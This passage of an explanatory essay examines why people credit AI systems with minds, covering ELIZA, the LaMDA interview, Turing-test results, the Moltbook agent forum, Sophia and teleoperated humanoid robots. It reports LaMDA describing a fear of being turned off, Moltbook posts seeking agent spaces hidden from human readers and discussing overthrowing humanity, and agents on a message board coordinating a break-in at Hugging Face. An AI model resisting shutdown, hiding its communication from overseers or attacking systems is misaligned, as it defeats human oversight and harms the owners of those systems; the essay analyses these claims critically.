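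It is unclear how much this limits AI research as a whole. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, search could automate much of the work even without good judgement about which questions to ask. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended.

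Anthropic also has some evidence that its models' research judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would do next. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested a better step than the researcher in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview did so in 64%. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model judged the suggestions, so these figures are rough. Models may be able to help researchers notice mistakes, but they don't seem ready to replace researchers' judgement.

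### Which parts of the loop still need people

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both go beyond helping a researcher write code, since they can run for days and find improvements that people then use or study. But each automates only part of a self-improving loop:

| Part of the loop | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to improve | People | People |
| Creating the test | People | People |
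| Proposing changes | AI | AI |
| Scoring changes | Automatic | Automatic |
| Selecting versions to build on | Fixed rules | Fixed rules |
| Improving the search system | AI can improve the prompts | AI improves its tools and workflow |
| Training the underlying model | People, with a 1% time saving from AI | People |
| Catching false successes | Automatic tests and human experts | Mostly people |

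If AI became a reliable judge of research, it could take over more of the checking, and developers could use it to train models for open-ended research. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI reviewer found many of the same faults as the human experts, though it listed the serious ones alongside minor complaints. But both papers in the study were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A better test would check whether the reviewer could tell good papers from bad ones.

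## Chatbots taken for persons

An automated search for better code relies on a score, but a person chatting with a program must judge it by how its replies read. On that basis, people have credited programs with understanding and feelings since the 1960s, even when very simple processing produced the replies.

### ELIZA's keyword rules

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, which IEEE Spectrum describes as the first chatbot, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966. The program scanned each typed sentence for keywords and picked the highest-ranked one. It used a pattern attached to that keyword to split the sentence into parts, then used another rule to combine some of those parts with stock words. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) compared this to a foreigner who catches only the words "I am" and politely repeats the rest as a question.

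The invented exchange below uses simplified versions of these rules:

| Typed sentence | Rule | ELIZA's reply |
|---|---|---|
| I am dreading Friday. | "I am" + anything becomes "How long have you been" + the rest | How long have you been dreading Friday? |
| You never listen to me. | "you" + anything + "me" becomes "What makes you think I" + the middle + "you" | What makes you think I never listen to you? |
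| The exam lasts three hours. | No keyword, so a stock remark | Please go on. |
| Thank you for helping me. | The "you ... me" rule again | What makes you think I for helping you? |

The second reply seems perceptive, even a little defensive. The same rule produces nonsense in the last row because ELIZA has no knowledge of grammar, exams or hurt feelings.

Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, who can pretend to know almost nothing without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum observed that speakers credited their partner with background knowledge and insight that they had supplied themselves.

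Weizenbaum hoped that explaining how ELIZA worked would stop people from taking it for a person, but it often didn't. According to IEEE Spectrum, people wanted privacy when they confided in ELIZA. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

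### What LaMDA told Blake Lemoine

LaMDA, Google's language model for building chatbots, could discuss far more than ELIZA could. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, began talking to it in late 2021 to test whether it produced hateful or discriminatory language. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) reports that Lemoine became curious when LaMDA talked about its rights and personhood.

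The following spring, Lemoine sent Google executives an interview he and a colleague had conducted with LaMDA. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), he told the model he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA replied: "Absolutely. I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." When he asked what it was afraid of, it described a deep fear of being turned off, which it said would be "exactly like death for me".

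This is weak evidence because the questions presumed sentience. A language model continues the text it receives, so such questions make it more likely to answer as a sentient machine would. Its training data would have included plenty of science fiction in which machines give such answers. In *Interview with a squirrel*, on AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane shows that OpenAI's GPT-3 would take on almost any role in this way. When interviewed as the Chicago River, it replied that it quite enjoyed the green dye people pour in for St Patrick's Day.

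Lemoine invited Tiku to try LaMDA, and she asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It replied that it thought of itself as "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine said she had never treated it like a person, so it had acted like the robot she wanted. But if LaMDA gives people the answer they seem to want, its answers to Lemoine are no better evidence than its answer to Tiku.

Some of LaMDA's answers were also false. They described it enjoying time with friends and family, meditating every day and feeling lonely after days without conversation. A model like this computes only when someone sends it text, so it could not have experienced days without conversation. When Lemoine asked about such inventions, LaMDA replied that it was trying to empathise.

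The published interview reads more smoothly than the nine conversations it was drawn from. Lemoine and his colleague combined them, changed the order of some exchanges and reworded some of their own questions. Lemoine disclosed these changes and marked the edited questions. He did not reword LaMDA's replies, though he sometimes joined several into one.

Google said its staff had reviewed the claim and found no evidence for it and a lot against it. The company put Lemoine on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy, and Mind Matters' *A Chat with Blake Lemoine on Google and AI Sentience* reports that he later lost his job over the claim. Agüera y Arcas, one of the executives who rejected the claim, had just written in The Economist that he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent.

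Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Tiku that machines can now "mindlessly generate words", but that people haven't learned to stop imagining a mind behind them. Popular Science's *Unpacking Google's 'sentient' AI controversy* reports that Marcus compared the systems to Scrabble players who score points with words from a language they don't speak.

None of this proves that LaMDA had no feelings. There is no agreed test for sentience, as Lemoine acknowledged, and a being with feelings could also follow leading questions. But an interview like his would have read much the same whether or not LaMDA had feelings. It is also poor evidence of purpose, because if LaMDA had a lasting wish to be recognised as a person, one would expect some sign of it when a reporter asked.

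### How many people credit chatbots with minds

Lemoine's belief is less unusual than the reaction to it suggests. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States for their 2024 paper "Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models". About two-thirds thought it at least possible that ChatGPT had some conscious experience, and more frequent users tended to give higher ratings. That share includes everyone who did not rule the idea out completely, so most of them were probably far from convinced.

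When Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues asked a more direct question in a 2023 survey, the figure was lower, with about one in five American adults believing that some existing AI systems were sentient. Both surveys predate today's models, and both concern feelings and experience, not general intelligence. Someone can believe that a chatbot feels something without thinking it could do most jobs, or the reverse.

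### GPT-4.5 in the Turing test

Interviews like Lemoine's lack a comparison with a real person, which Turing's imitation game can provide. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this game with 284 psychology students and paid online participants. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes, then had to identify the person. The person and the AI system each had the task of convincing the judge that they were human, and neither received the other's messages.

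An earlier experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), used a version of the test in which each judge talked to only one partner. Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time. The three-way game is harder because a system has to seem more human than an actual person.

Some of the models received only brief instructions to pass as human. Others also received a persona, that of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, usually writes fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. The results across 1,023 games were:

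| System | Persona | Games in which the judge picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

A perfect imitation would score 50%, because the judge could only guess. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, so it matched the judges' idea of a person better than the real people did. Judges could usually tell ELIZA from a person, so they weren't just guessing or accepting any program as human.

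Jones and Bergen regard this as the first solid evidence of a system passing the standard three-way test. The result shows that a model can pass for a human stranger in a short text conversation, which would be useful for fraud as well as customer service. Participants who often used chatbots were no better than other participants at spotting them.

This result is much weaker evidence of general intelligence. Judges mostly made small talk, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only about 12% of games. The most common reasons they gave for their verdicts concerned style, such as typos and slang. Ignorance was one of the better clues that a partner was human, so GPT-4.5 did better partly because its persona instructions were not to show wide knowledge. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

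One could object that the people who wrote the persona deserve the credit. Jones and Bergen call this "a distinction without a difference", since developers could train the same manner into a model. They also argue that superficial tricks cannot explain a win over a real person. The first reply is fair, but the second seems too strong, because a model can beat a real person through style if the judge decides by style. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it received the persona, although the model was the same. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests how humanlike a system is and does not directly measure intelligence.

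### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Only agents were supposed to post, while people watched. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model use its owner's files and messaging apps. Within days, posts on the site discussed overthrowing humanity and announced a religion called Crustafarianism. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Karpathy called the site the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had recently seen. He later called it a "dumpster fire", according to *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026).

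Karpathy shared a post asking for private spaces where people could not read what agents wrote to each other. MIT Technology Review found that a person posing as a bot had written it, according to Business Today (2026). Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI, which made such posing easy. Wiz also found that Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 people. Gal Nagli, who worked on the investigation, told Huamani that he had used his own agent to register a million accounts.

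Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's description of Moltbook as "more puppetry than autonomy". Cobus Greyling of the software company Kore.ai, quoted in the same article, overstated human control when he said that nothing happened on the site without explicit human direction. People created the agents and gave them personalities, but OpenClaw then activated each agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post, without anyone having to approve each message.

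Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use this schedule to separate the agents' own posts from those that people had prompted. An agent that runs by itself should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person's requests arrive at any time. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between posts}}{\text{average gap}}$$

Li treated a value below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a value above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

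These percentages are unreliable. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts on a random half of those occasions has a coefficient of about 0.71, so it doesn't count as autonomous even though nobody prompted it. Moltbook also shut down for 44 hours in early February because of the security problems. If the shutdown is included, an agent with nine gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a coefficient of 1.5 and looks human. Conversely, a person's script that posts advertisements on a timer would look autonomous.

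Li's main check on the method is the shutdown, since every account had to log in again afterwards. But Li gives two incompatible versions of what happened next. In one, the human-influenced accounts came back first, and in the other, the automatic ones did.

Li also looked for the earliest post on each of six themes that had attracted attention, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown:

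| Theme | Timing of the first account's posts | Fall in the theme's share after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold |
| Agents writing about "my human" | Unclear | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Unclear | 1.6-fold |

None of the themes began with a clearly autonomous account, and Li concludes that people were behind most of them. The declines in these themes are weak evidence for this, because the phrase "my human" declined more than Crustafarianism did, even though it came from the instructions Moltbook gave to every agent. Li also treats the absurd humour of the first Crustafarian post as a sign of a human writer, but language models can easily produce that kind of humour.

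So people probably started much of the alarming material, but nobody knows the exact share. It was also rarer than the screenshots made it seem. Before the shutdown, posts hostile to humans made up 0.43% of the total, or about one in 230. A study cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that a tenth of the posts received nearly 97% of the upvotes, so anyone browsing the most popular posts saw a very unusual selection.

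The posts that agents did write themselves can also be explained without a hidden motive. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told Huamani that the models had been trained on Reddit posts and on science fiction about AI. An agent told to post on such a site will therefore produce something like a Reddit comment full of science-fiction themes. The setting has the same effect here as the leading questions had in Lemoine's interview.

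The rest was a huge number of agents reading and answering one another with little conversation. About 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in human social networks. Four accounts, probably under common control, wrote almost a third of all comments, nearly all of them on a single day.

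*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that Moltbook may have been a thin imitation of human behaviour online, or that social behaviour among agents takes a different form. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents barely adapted to one another or to feedback. Work cited in *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found instead that agents shifted towards the kind of content that earned upvotes, but even if they did, copying popular content does not require a plan.

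Moltbook therefore offers little evidence of purpose. The message board used in July's attack on Hugging Face is much better evidence, because agents divided up work on it and then broke into real systems. The attack is also a reason not to dismiss all communication between agents as theatre, even though much of Moltbook was.

### Marcus's charge that belief in AGI rests on the ELIZA effect

In an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society, Marcus called language models "deeply flawed imitators that are preying on the Eliza effect". He was attacking the belief that AGI is close, and said society was betting about a trillion dollars on it. R&D World contrasts his argument with Brockman's statement that he was "70 to 80%" of the way to thinking AGI had arrived.

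Marcus is right that impressions from conversation are unreliable. Intelligent people, some of them experts, believed more about ELIZA, LaMDA and Moltbook than the evidence supported. Some of Brockman's evidence also relies on such impressions. He described a physicist who gave a model a problem he had been working on, got a solution 12 hours later and felt for the first time that a model was thinking. Only the solution, if it is correct, supports Brockman's case.

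The ELIZA effect cannot explain results that don't depend on anyone's impression. Fluent writing does not help a system get a Lean proof past the checking software, pass the automatic tests of a repaired program, or win an ARC-AGI-3 game. Impressions and task results can differ widely. In Jones and Bergen's results, judges took ELIZA for a person about as often as they took GPT-4o for one, yet GPT-4o can write working programs and ELIZA can only rearrange sentences. If the ELIZA effect also explained task scores, ELIZA should score about as well as GPT-4o.

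Scores can mislead for other reasons, such as training on similar tasks or a harness that does part of the work. Marcus raises several of these objections and also points to simple failures, such as models that cannot label the parts of an elephant. These are better arguments than the ELIZA effect because new tests can settle them. Whether AGI has been achieved also depends on how it is defined. Before Astra's release, Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it had been, but his example was an agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Someone who accepts that definition may be setting a low standard, but isn't necessarily imagining that the system has a mind.

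A high score on one test does not show that a system is generally intelligent, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in a model. A person who can prove a research theorem can almost certainly also notice that a shop is losing money on every metal cube it sells, but a model needs a separate test for each ability. Inferring one ability from the other is a natural mistake, similar to that of ELIZA's users, who assumed that the program knew what a boat was because it asked about boats as a therapist would.

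## Sophia and other talking robots on stage

Sophia, a talking robot that the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics first showed in 2016, often chose its replies in a similar way to ELIZA. ELIZA's users saw only typed words, but Sophia also smiled and turned its head as it spoke. Some people took it for an early form of general intelligence, and its makers encouraged that belief.

### How Sophia talked and moved

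The fullest account of the robot is *Sophia Robot* (Riccio, 2021), by a theatre professor who wrote dialogue for Hanson's robots and was the company's creative director until early 2019. Riccio reports that the robot had more than 30 small motors, many connected to the inside of its flexible face. Cameras detected and followed a person's face, and software compared the face with about 30 stored ones. If it found a match, the robot widened its eyes, tilted its head and greeted the person by name.

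To answer a question, the robot sent a recording to Google's servers, which returned a line of lower-case text without punctuation. A program searched this text for keywords and chose a reply, usually one that people had written in advance. Writers also added codes to the dialogue that controlled the robot's facial movements. The system usually failed to handle long sentences with several clauses.

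When the program was slow, the robot made programmed movements so that it seemed to be thinking. The writers also presented Sophia as a young robot that was still learning, so that its mistakes would seem endearing. For an earlier robot modelled on Einstein, Riccio covered such lapses by writing an apology in which the robot said it had been thinking about black holes. ELIZA's therapist script had excused that program's lapses in a similar way.

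Ben Goertzel, for whose book Legg had coined "AGI", was then the company's chief scientist. Goertzel lists three systems that controlled the robot at different times:

| System | Source of the words | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline editor | A complete script | Speeches, and some interviews with questions known in advance |
| Chatbot | Mostly prepared replies, which a program selected | Unplanned conversation |
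| OpenCog | Experimental reasoning software, designed with AGI in mind | Mostly research |

*The complicated truth about Sophia the robot* (Ayush Computer Technology, 2018) reproduces a CNBC article in which Goertzel compared Sophia to a laptop, which can run many different programs. There was therefore no single answer to how intelligent Sophia was.

At first, writers scripted about 90% of Sophia's events. In July 2018, the robot followed a script when it addressed the fossil skeleton known as Lucy in Addis Ababa and asked what her friends had been like. A script for a banking seminar specified when Sophia should look sad or angry as it listed the emotions it could show. At a technology conference in Mumbai in 2017, it gave a scripted 20-minute speech and then answered questions as a chatbot.

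Hanson Robotics also used a hybrid mode. The company explains in *Sophia*, an undated page written in the robot's voice, that writers scripted some of these interactions and that they were "navigated semi-autonomously with human assistance". A person could help steer a conversation as it happened, and the audience had no easy way to tell.

Unplanned questions gave a better idea of what the software could do. In *An interview with the artificially intelligent robot Sophia*, Edwards (2017) asked Sophia at the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2017 whether it had seen *Blade Runner*. Sophia sensibly asked whether he meant the film or the original book. But when he asked how it learned things, it replied, "What are your opinions on the Bitcoin bubble?" Edwards still thought it got enough right to show how much better such robots would become.

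This is a clear example of the first-step fallacy. Goertzel, one of Sophia's makers, presented her as the first step in a robot-assisted future, according to an account of the Web Summit show that Hanson Robotics reproduces. But adding thousands more prepared replies could improve a keyword program without bringing it any closer to understanding a question its writers had not expected.

### From a festival stage to Saudi citizenship

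Sophia first appeared in public in March 2016 at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas. In a CNBC interview, David Hanson, the company's founder, asked Sophia whether it wanted to destroy humans. It answered that it did, and the clip drew millions of views. Riccio reports that Audrey Brown, one of the robot's writers, had written that line and others like it to get media attention.

The American news programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with Sophia in October 2016. In April 2017 the robot appeared on *The Tonight Show*, where it beat Jimmy Fallon at rock-paper-scissors. That October it spoke at a United Nations meeting in New York about technological change. Riccio lists a script by the company's writing team for that appearance. Hanson was also on the panel, and UN News' *A robot’s ‘father’ discusses progress in artificial intelligence* (2017) quotes him as saying that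 such robots could help in education, factories, and search and rescue.

On 25 October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that it had made Sophia a citizen. Hanson and his staff had not expected this. On the same day, the Saudi government presented its plans for Neom, a $500 billion development where it expected robots to outnumber people one day. The government never defined what the robot's citizenship meant, and Riccio says it had no legal status. Some of the women who wrote for Sophia wanted the company to give the citizenship back because Saudi women had fewer rights than the robot now appeared to have, but the company kept it.

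The following month, the United Nations Development Programme named Sophia an "Innovation Champion". Hanson Robotics charged $30,000 to $50,000 for an appearance and $200,000 or more for a commercial. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, it had four or five slightly different Sophias touring at once, so it is unclear which one held Saudi citizenship.

### Goertzel's defence and LeCun's attack

Hanson told a late-night television host in 2017 that Sophia was "basically alive". Goertzel was more careful in The Verge's *Sophia the robot's co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017), saying, "None of this is what I would call AGI", though he thought the robot's combination of perception, movement and dialogue was cutting-edge. Most of Sophia's dialogue came from a simple decision tree, in which a given input leads to a given reply.

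Goertzel nevertheless defended the impression that Sophia made. He argued that audiences would not understand an explanation of probabilistic logic, but that a smiling robot face made them feel that AGI might be near. He expected AGI within five to ten years, so he thought that believing it had already arrived was a smaller error than believing it never would. He also said that the benefits of international publicity for a start-up were obvious.

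Goertzel's forecast looks less far-fetched now than it did in 2017, but Sophia's face still doesn't support it, because the face would have been just as persuasive if AGI had been centuries away. People who learn to judge AI by its manner are also likely to overlook capable systems that have no face, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were programs exchanging text.

LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, attacked Sophia in January 2018 after Business Insider published another interview with it. He wrote on Twitter, "This is to AI as prestidigitation is to real magic", and suggested the names "Potemkin AI" and "Wizard-of-Oz AI". The Verge's *Facebook’s head of AI really hates Sophia the robot* reports that a reply from Sophia's account said the robot was "a bit hurt" and did not pretend to be something it was not. A person wrote that reply. LeCun then called the robot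 a puppet, and The Daily Dot quotes him as saying it had "no feeling, no opinions, and zero understanding of what it says".

Goertzel replied by criticising Facebook for letting people use it to spread Russian propaganda, according to Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*. He also said he had never pretended that Sophia was close to human-level intelligence. His own statements largely support this, but Hanson gave a very different impression when he called Sophia "basically alive".

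The company also answered LeCun through the robot, in a speech Riccio wrote for Sophia for a London conference in June 2018. The speech raised the question of where emotion comes from if a robot can evoke it in people. That is an interesting question about the audience, but it does not address LeCun's charge that the robot understood nothing. Riccio argues elsewhere that Sophia is a work of art and that judging it by the standards of advanced AI misses the point. This would be a good defence if everyone knew they were watching a performance, but one Twitter user sincerely asked whether the robot or its makers had written the message about being hurt.

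"Puppet" is a slightly unfair description of the chatbot mode, where a program, not a person, chose most replies. But LeCun was right about the more important point, since choosing a prepared sentence by keywords requires very little understanding.

Hanson Robotics now concedes on its page that no AI is nearly as smart as a human, and that people help to write many of Sophia's "thoughts". The company also claims there that a test of Sophia's software found possible signs of "a rudimentary form of consciousness". The test used phi, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi devised to measure how far a system's parts form an integrated whole. Phi is evidence of consciousness only if Tononi's disputed theory is correct. Under that theory even very simple circuits can score above zero, so a positive score would show almost nothing about intelligence.

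### The Geneva press conference

On 7 July 2023, the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, presented nine humanoid robots to reporters at its AI for Good summit in Geneva. The moderator said the aim was to show the capabilities "and perhaps the limitations" of the latest robots. Many had recently received generative AI, meaning models that compose new text instead of choosing from prepared replies.

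The United Nations' *ITU / HUMANOID ROBOT PRESSER* (2023) records Sophia claiming that humanoid robots could lead more efficiently and effectively than people because they lack the same biases and emotions. When its creator disagreed, Sophia answered that people and AI could "create an effective synergy", according to Reuters' account in The Korea Times (2023). The simplest explanation for this quick change is that Sophia had no settled view and its software generated a suitable reply to each remark, much as LaMDA told Lemoine and Tiku different things about being a person.

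Another reporter asked Ameca, a robot made by the British company Engineered Arts, whether it intended to rebel against its creator. GRM Daily's *Robots assure they aren't taking over in "world's first human-robot press conference"* (2023) quotes its answer: "My creator has been nothing but kind to me". Grace, a robot in a nurse's uniform, said that it would not replace any existing jobs. Goertzel, who helped create Grace, asked if it was sure, and it said yes. Neither robot could influence what hospitals or other employers did.

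It is not clear how much of this was spontaneous. The Associated Press noted at the time that the organisers had not said to what extent people had scripted or programmed the answers. Reuters reported that some of the robots' makers were surprised by how sophisticated the answers were, which suggests that at least some of the answers came from language models.

The headlines left out this uncertainty. Pakistan's Express Tribune ran Reuters' story as *Robots say they won't steal jobs, rebel against humans* (2023). The German broadcaster DW titled its version *Robots reassure humans at first AI press conference* (2023), and its opening summary added that the robots had suggested they could be more efficient leaders. Only one robot had claimed this, and it dropped the claim when its creator objected.

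Headlines about robots reassuring humans treat a text generator's output as a statement of intent. Few editors would have run the story if a reporter had typed the same questions into a chatbot at home.

### What language models changed

Engineered Arts connected Ameca to OpenAI's language models. In such a robot, speech recognition turns a question into text, the model writes a reply, and other software converts the reply into a voice, lip movements and expressions. The sequence is much the same as Sophia's, except that a language model replaces the stock of prewritten replies.

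Language models made the robot's conversation much better. No one has to anticipate each question, and the robot can handle long sentences, follow-up questions and subjects its makers never considered. The improvement also counts against Hanson and Goertzel's account of a first step toward AGI. They hoped their OpenCog software would grow into AGI, but fluent robot speech came from language models that other companies had trained without a body.

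The body provides no further evidence of understanding. Ameca's language model should produce the same kinds of answer on a laptop if it is given the same question and instructions. A robot can send the model pictures from its cameras, which may let the model comment on a visitor's hat, but a phone can send pictures too. The body would provide new evidence if the robot used it to act on what it had heard, for instance by fetching an object someone had described only vaguely.

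A robot's facial expressions can suggest meaning that isn't there. Fortune (2023) reports that Ameca's reaction to the question about rebellion made people speculate that it was displeased. Sophia's designers used programmed movements to cover pauses, and a sideways glance used in the same way could easily look like annoyance.

### How a face changes people's judgement

Several experiments have tested how a robot's appearance affects what people think of it. For "Robots with Display Screens" (2013), Elizabeth Broadbent and colleagues had 30 people use a healthcare robot that helped them take their blood pressure. Each person used it three times, with a human-like face, a silver face or no face on its screen, in random order. The task was the same every time, but people rated the robot as having the most mind when it had the human-like face. They also rated it as more sociable and more alive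 with that face. Since everyone saw all three versions, some may have guessed the purpose of the study, which could have exaggerated the differences.

In "Can Machines Think?" (2008), Sören Krach and colleagues scanned the brains of 20 people while they played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate. The players believed that they faced a computer, a robot without human features, a human-like robot and a person in turn, but every opponent's moves came from a random sequence. Activity in brain areas associated with working out other people's intentions rose steadily from the computer to the plainer robot, the human-like robot and the person. The players also reported more fun and a greater sense of competition with the more human-like opponents.

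There were no intentions to work out, so the opponent's behaviour can't explain the difference. But brain activity is only indirect evidence of what the players believed, and the two robots differed in more than their faces.

In "Feeling Robots and Human Zombies" (2012), Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner showed 120 people a video of one robot, either from the front, showing its human-like face, or from behind, showing its wiring. Those who saw the face thought the robot was more able to feel, and found it more unnerving. Gray and Wegner linked the unease to the idea that a machine could feel, rather than to the idea that it could plan and act. A human-like face may therefore affect how conscious a robot seems more than how clever it seems.

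In "Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?" (2019), Serena Marchesi and colleagues found that people leaned slightly towards mechanical explanations of a humanoid robot's behaviour. They showed 106 people picture stories about iCub, a child-sized robot. For each story, participants moved a slider between a mechanical explanation, such as a calibration error, and a mental one, such as curiosity. The average was about 41 on a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental), although many participants accepted a mental explanation for some of the stories. They saw only still pictures, and might well have favoured mental explanations more for a robot that made eye contact and used their name.

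## Humanoid robots steered by people in demonstrations

Writers prepared most of Sophia's lines, but a person can also control a robot's movements while the audience watches. *Behind the Curtain* (Miller, 2026) describes a conference speaker who asked his humanoid robot for a hug. The robot embraced him and the audience applauded widely, but an operator with a virtual-reality (VR) headset, hidden from the audience, was controlling its every movement.

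Companies use teleoperation to train robots as well as to demonstrate them, so an operator's presence is not deceptive in itself. A demonstration misleads viewers when they credit the robot with the operator's skill.

### How an operator controls a robot

In a typical set-up, the operator wears a headset and either holds a controller in each hand or lets cameras track their bare hands. Control then works roughly like this:

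1. Cameras in the robot's head send a picture to the headset.
2. The operator reaches for an object, and the equipment measures where the operator's hands are.
3. Software calculates which joint angles would put the robot's hands in the matching position. It has to allow for arms of a different length that bend in different ways.
4. The motors move the robot's joints, and the operator sees the result and corrects it.

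Robots often move slowly when people steer them, partly because each correction takes time. The picture has to reach the operator, the operator has to react and the command has to travel back. If this takes 0.3 seconds in total, a robot hand moving at half a metre per second travels 15 centimetres before the correction arrives, enough to knock over a glass. At a tenth of a metre per second, it travels only 3 centimetres.

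A person steering a walking robot could not correct its balance fast enough to keep it upright. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?*, a humanoid's own software rebalances it hundreds of times a second. At 200 corrections a second, a delay of 0.3 seconds would mean missing 60 of them. So the operator usually chooses where the robot goes, and the robot's software controls its footing and balance.

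Some operators use a joystick and buttons instead. A button can start a prepared gesture, such as a wave, which the software blends with whatever the robot is already doing.

Sometimes people help with a robot's balance too. At a robot race that Miller attended, two engineers steered a humanoid by keyboard and remote control, and two more supported a frame that would catch it if it fell. The camera operator stayed close to the team but showed only the robot.

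### Why companies record their operators

Developers can use any teleoperated task as training data. The robot records its camera images, its joint positions and the movements the operator made it perform. Developers then train a neural network to produce the same movements when it receives similar images. This resembles training a language model to predict the next word, except that the network predicts movements.

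Sanctuary AI, a robot maker, says in *AI Robotics and the Case for Teleoperation* that its recordings also include touch. A glass and a plastic cup can look the same, but a robot has to grip them differently. The company also uses teleoperation to test hardware, since there is little point in training an AI system to pick up a glass if the robot's hands can't hold one.

The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a "robot puppeteer", Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. Companies need this work because there is no supply of movement data comparable to the huge amount of text on the internet. The Russian news site The Insider reports that developers spend more than $100 million a year on real-world training data. In China, workers at dozens of state centres wear VR headsets and exoskeletons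 to show robots how to open a microwave or wipe a table.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text that language models train on, and he expects humanoids to need even more data. If a year of teleoperation equaled a year of reading, 1,000 operators would need a century to produce as much data as the language models' text. The comparison is crude, but it explains why companies also pay people in more than 50 countries to film themselves ironing and washing up.

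### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla announced a humanoid robot in August 2021, before it had one to show. A performer in a black and white bodysuit danced on stage instead. Futurism treats this as an early example of misleading robot marketing. That seems a little harsh, because Musk told the audience right afterwards that the dancer was not a real robot.

Later demonstrations were harder to interpret. In January 2024, Musk posted a video of the robot, by then called Optimus, folding a shirt. Viewers spotted an operator's hand at the edge of the picture, moving in step with the robot's. Musk wrote in a follow-up post that Optimus could not yet fold a shirt autonomously.

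On 10 October 2024, Optimus robots walked among the guests at a Tesla event near Los Angeles, poured drinks and chatted. People controlled part of this remotely, and Musk did not mention it on stage, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. Some guests learned of it by asking. In one widely shared clip, a robot's voice acknowledged that a human was assisting it. Bloomberg reported a few days later that the robots had walked using their own software, while Tesla staff oversaw much of their interaction with guests.

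Walking through a crowd is difficult for a robot, so Tesla had something real to show. But Optimus seemed intelligent because of its conversation, and anyone impressed by its quick replies may have been judging a Tesla employee. Tesla could have made this clear to everyone with one sentence from the stage. Instead, guests got different answers depending on whom they asked, and most people who watched the clips online could not ask anyone.

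By October 2025, viewers had learned to be suspicious of robot demonstrations. When Tesla posted a video of Optimus practising kung fu, Musk said that AI, not a human operator, was controlling the robot. Outsiders can't verify that from the video. Even if he was right, Optimus may have been repeating a practised sequence without choosing any of the moves.

That December, a visitor to a Tesla event in Miami filmed an Optimus knocking over some water bottles, raising both hands to its head and falling backwards. Many viewers concluded that an operator had taken off the headset without disconnecting first. The gesture fits that explanation well, but the clip does not prove it.

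### What 1X's NEO did alone

1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, launched its humanoid home robot NEO on 28 October 2025. It weighs about 30 kilograms, has a soft body in a knitted suit and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) write that NEO can fold laundry, organise shelves and tidy rooms at the press of a button. If NEO does not know a chore, the owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely.

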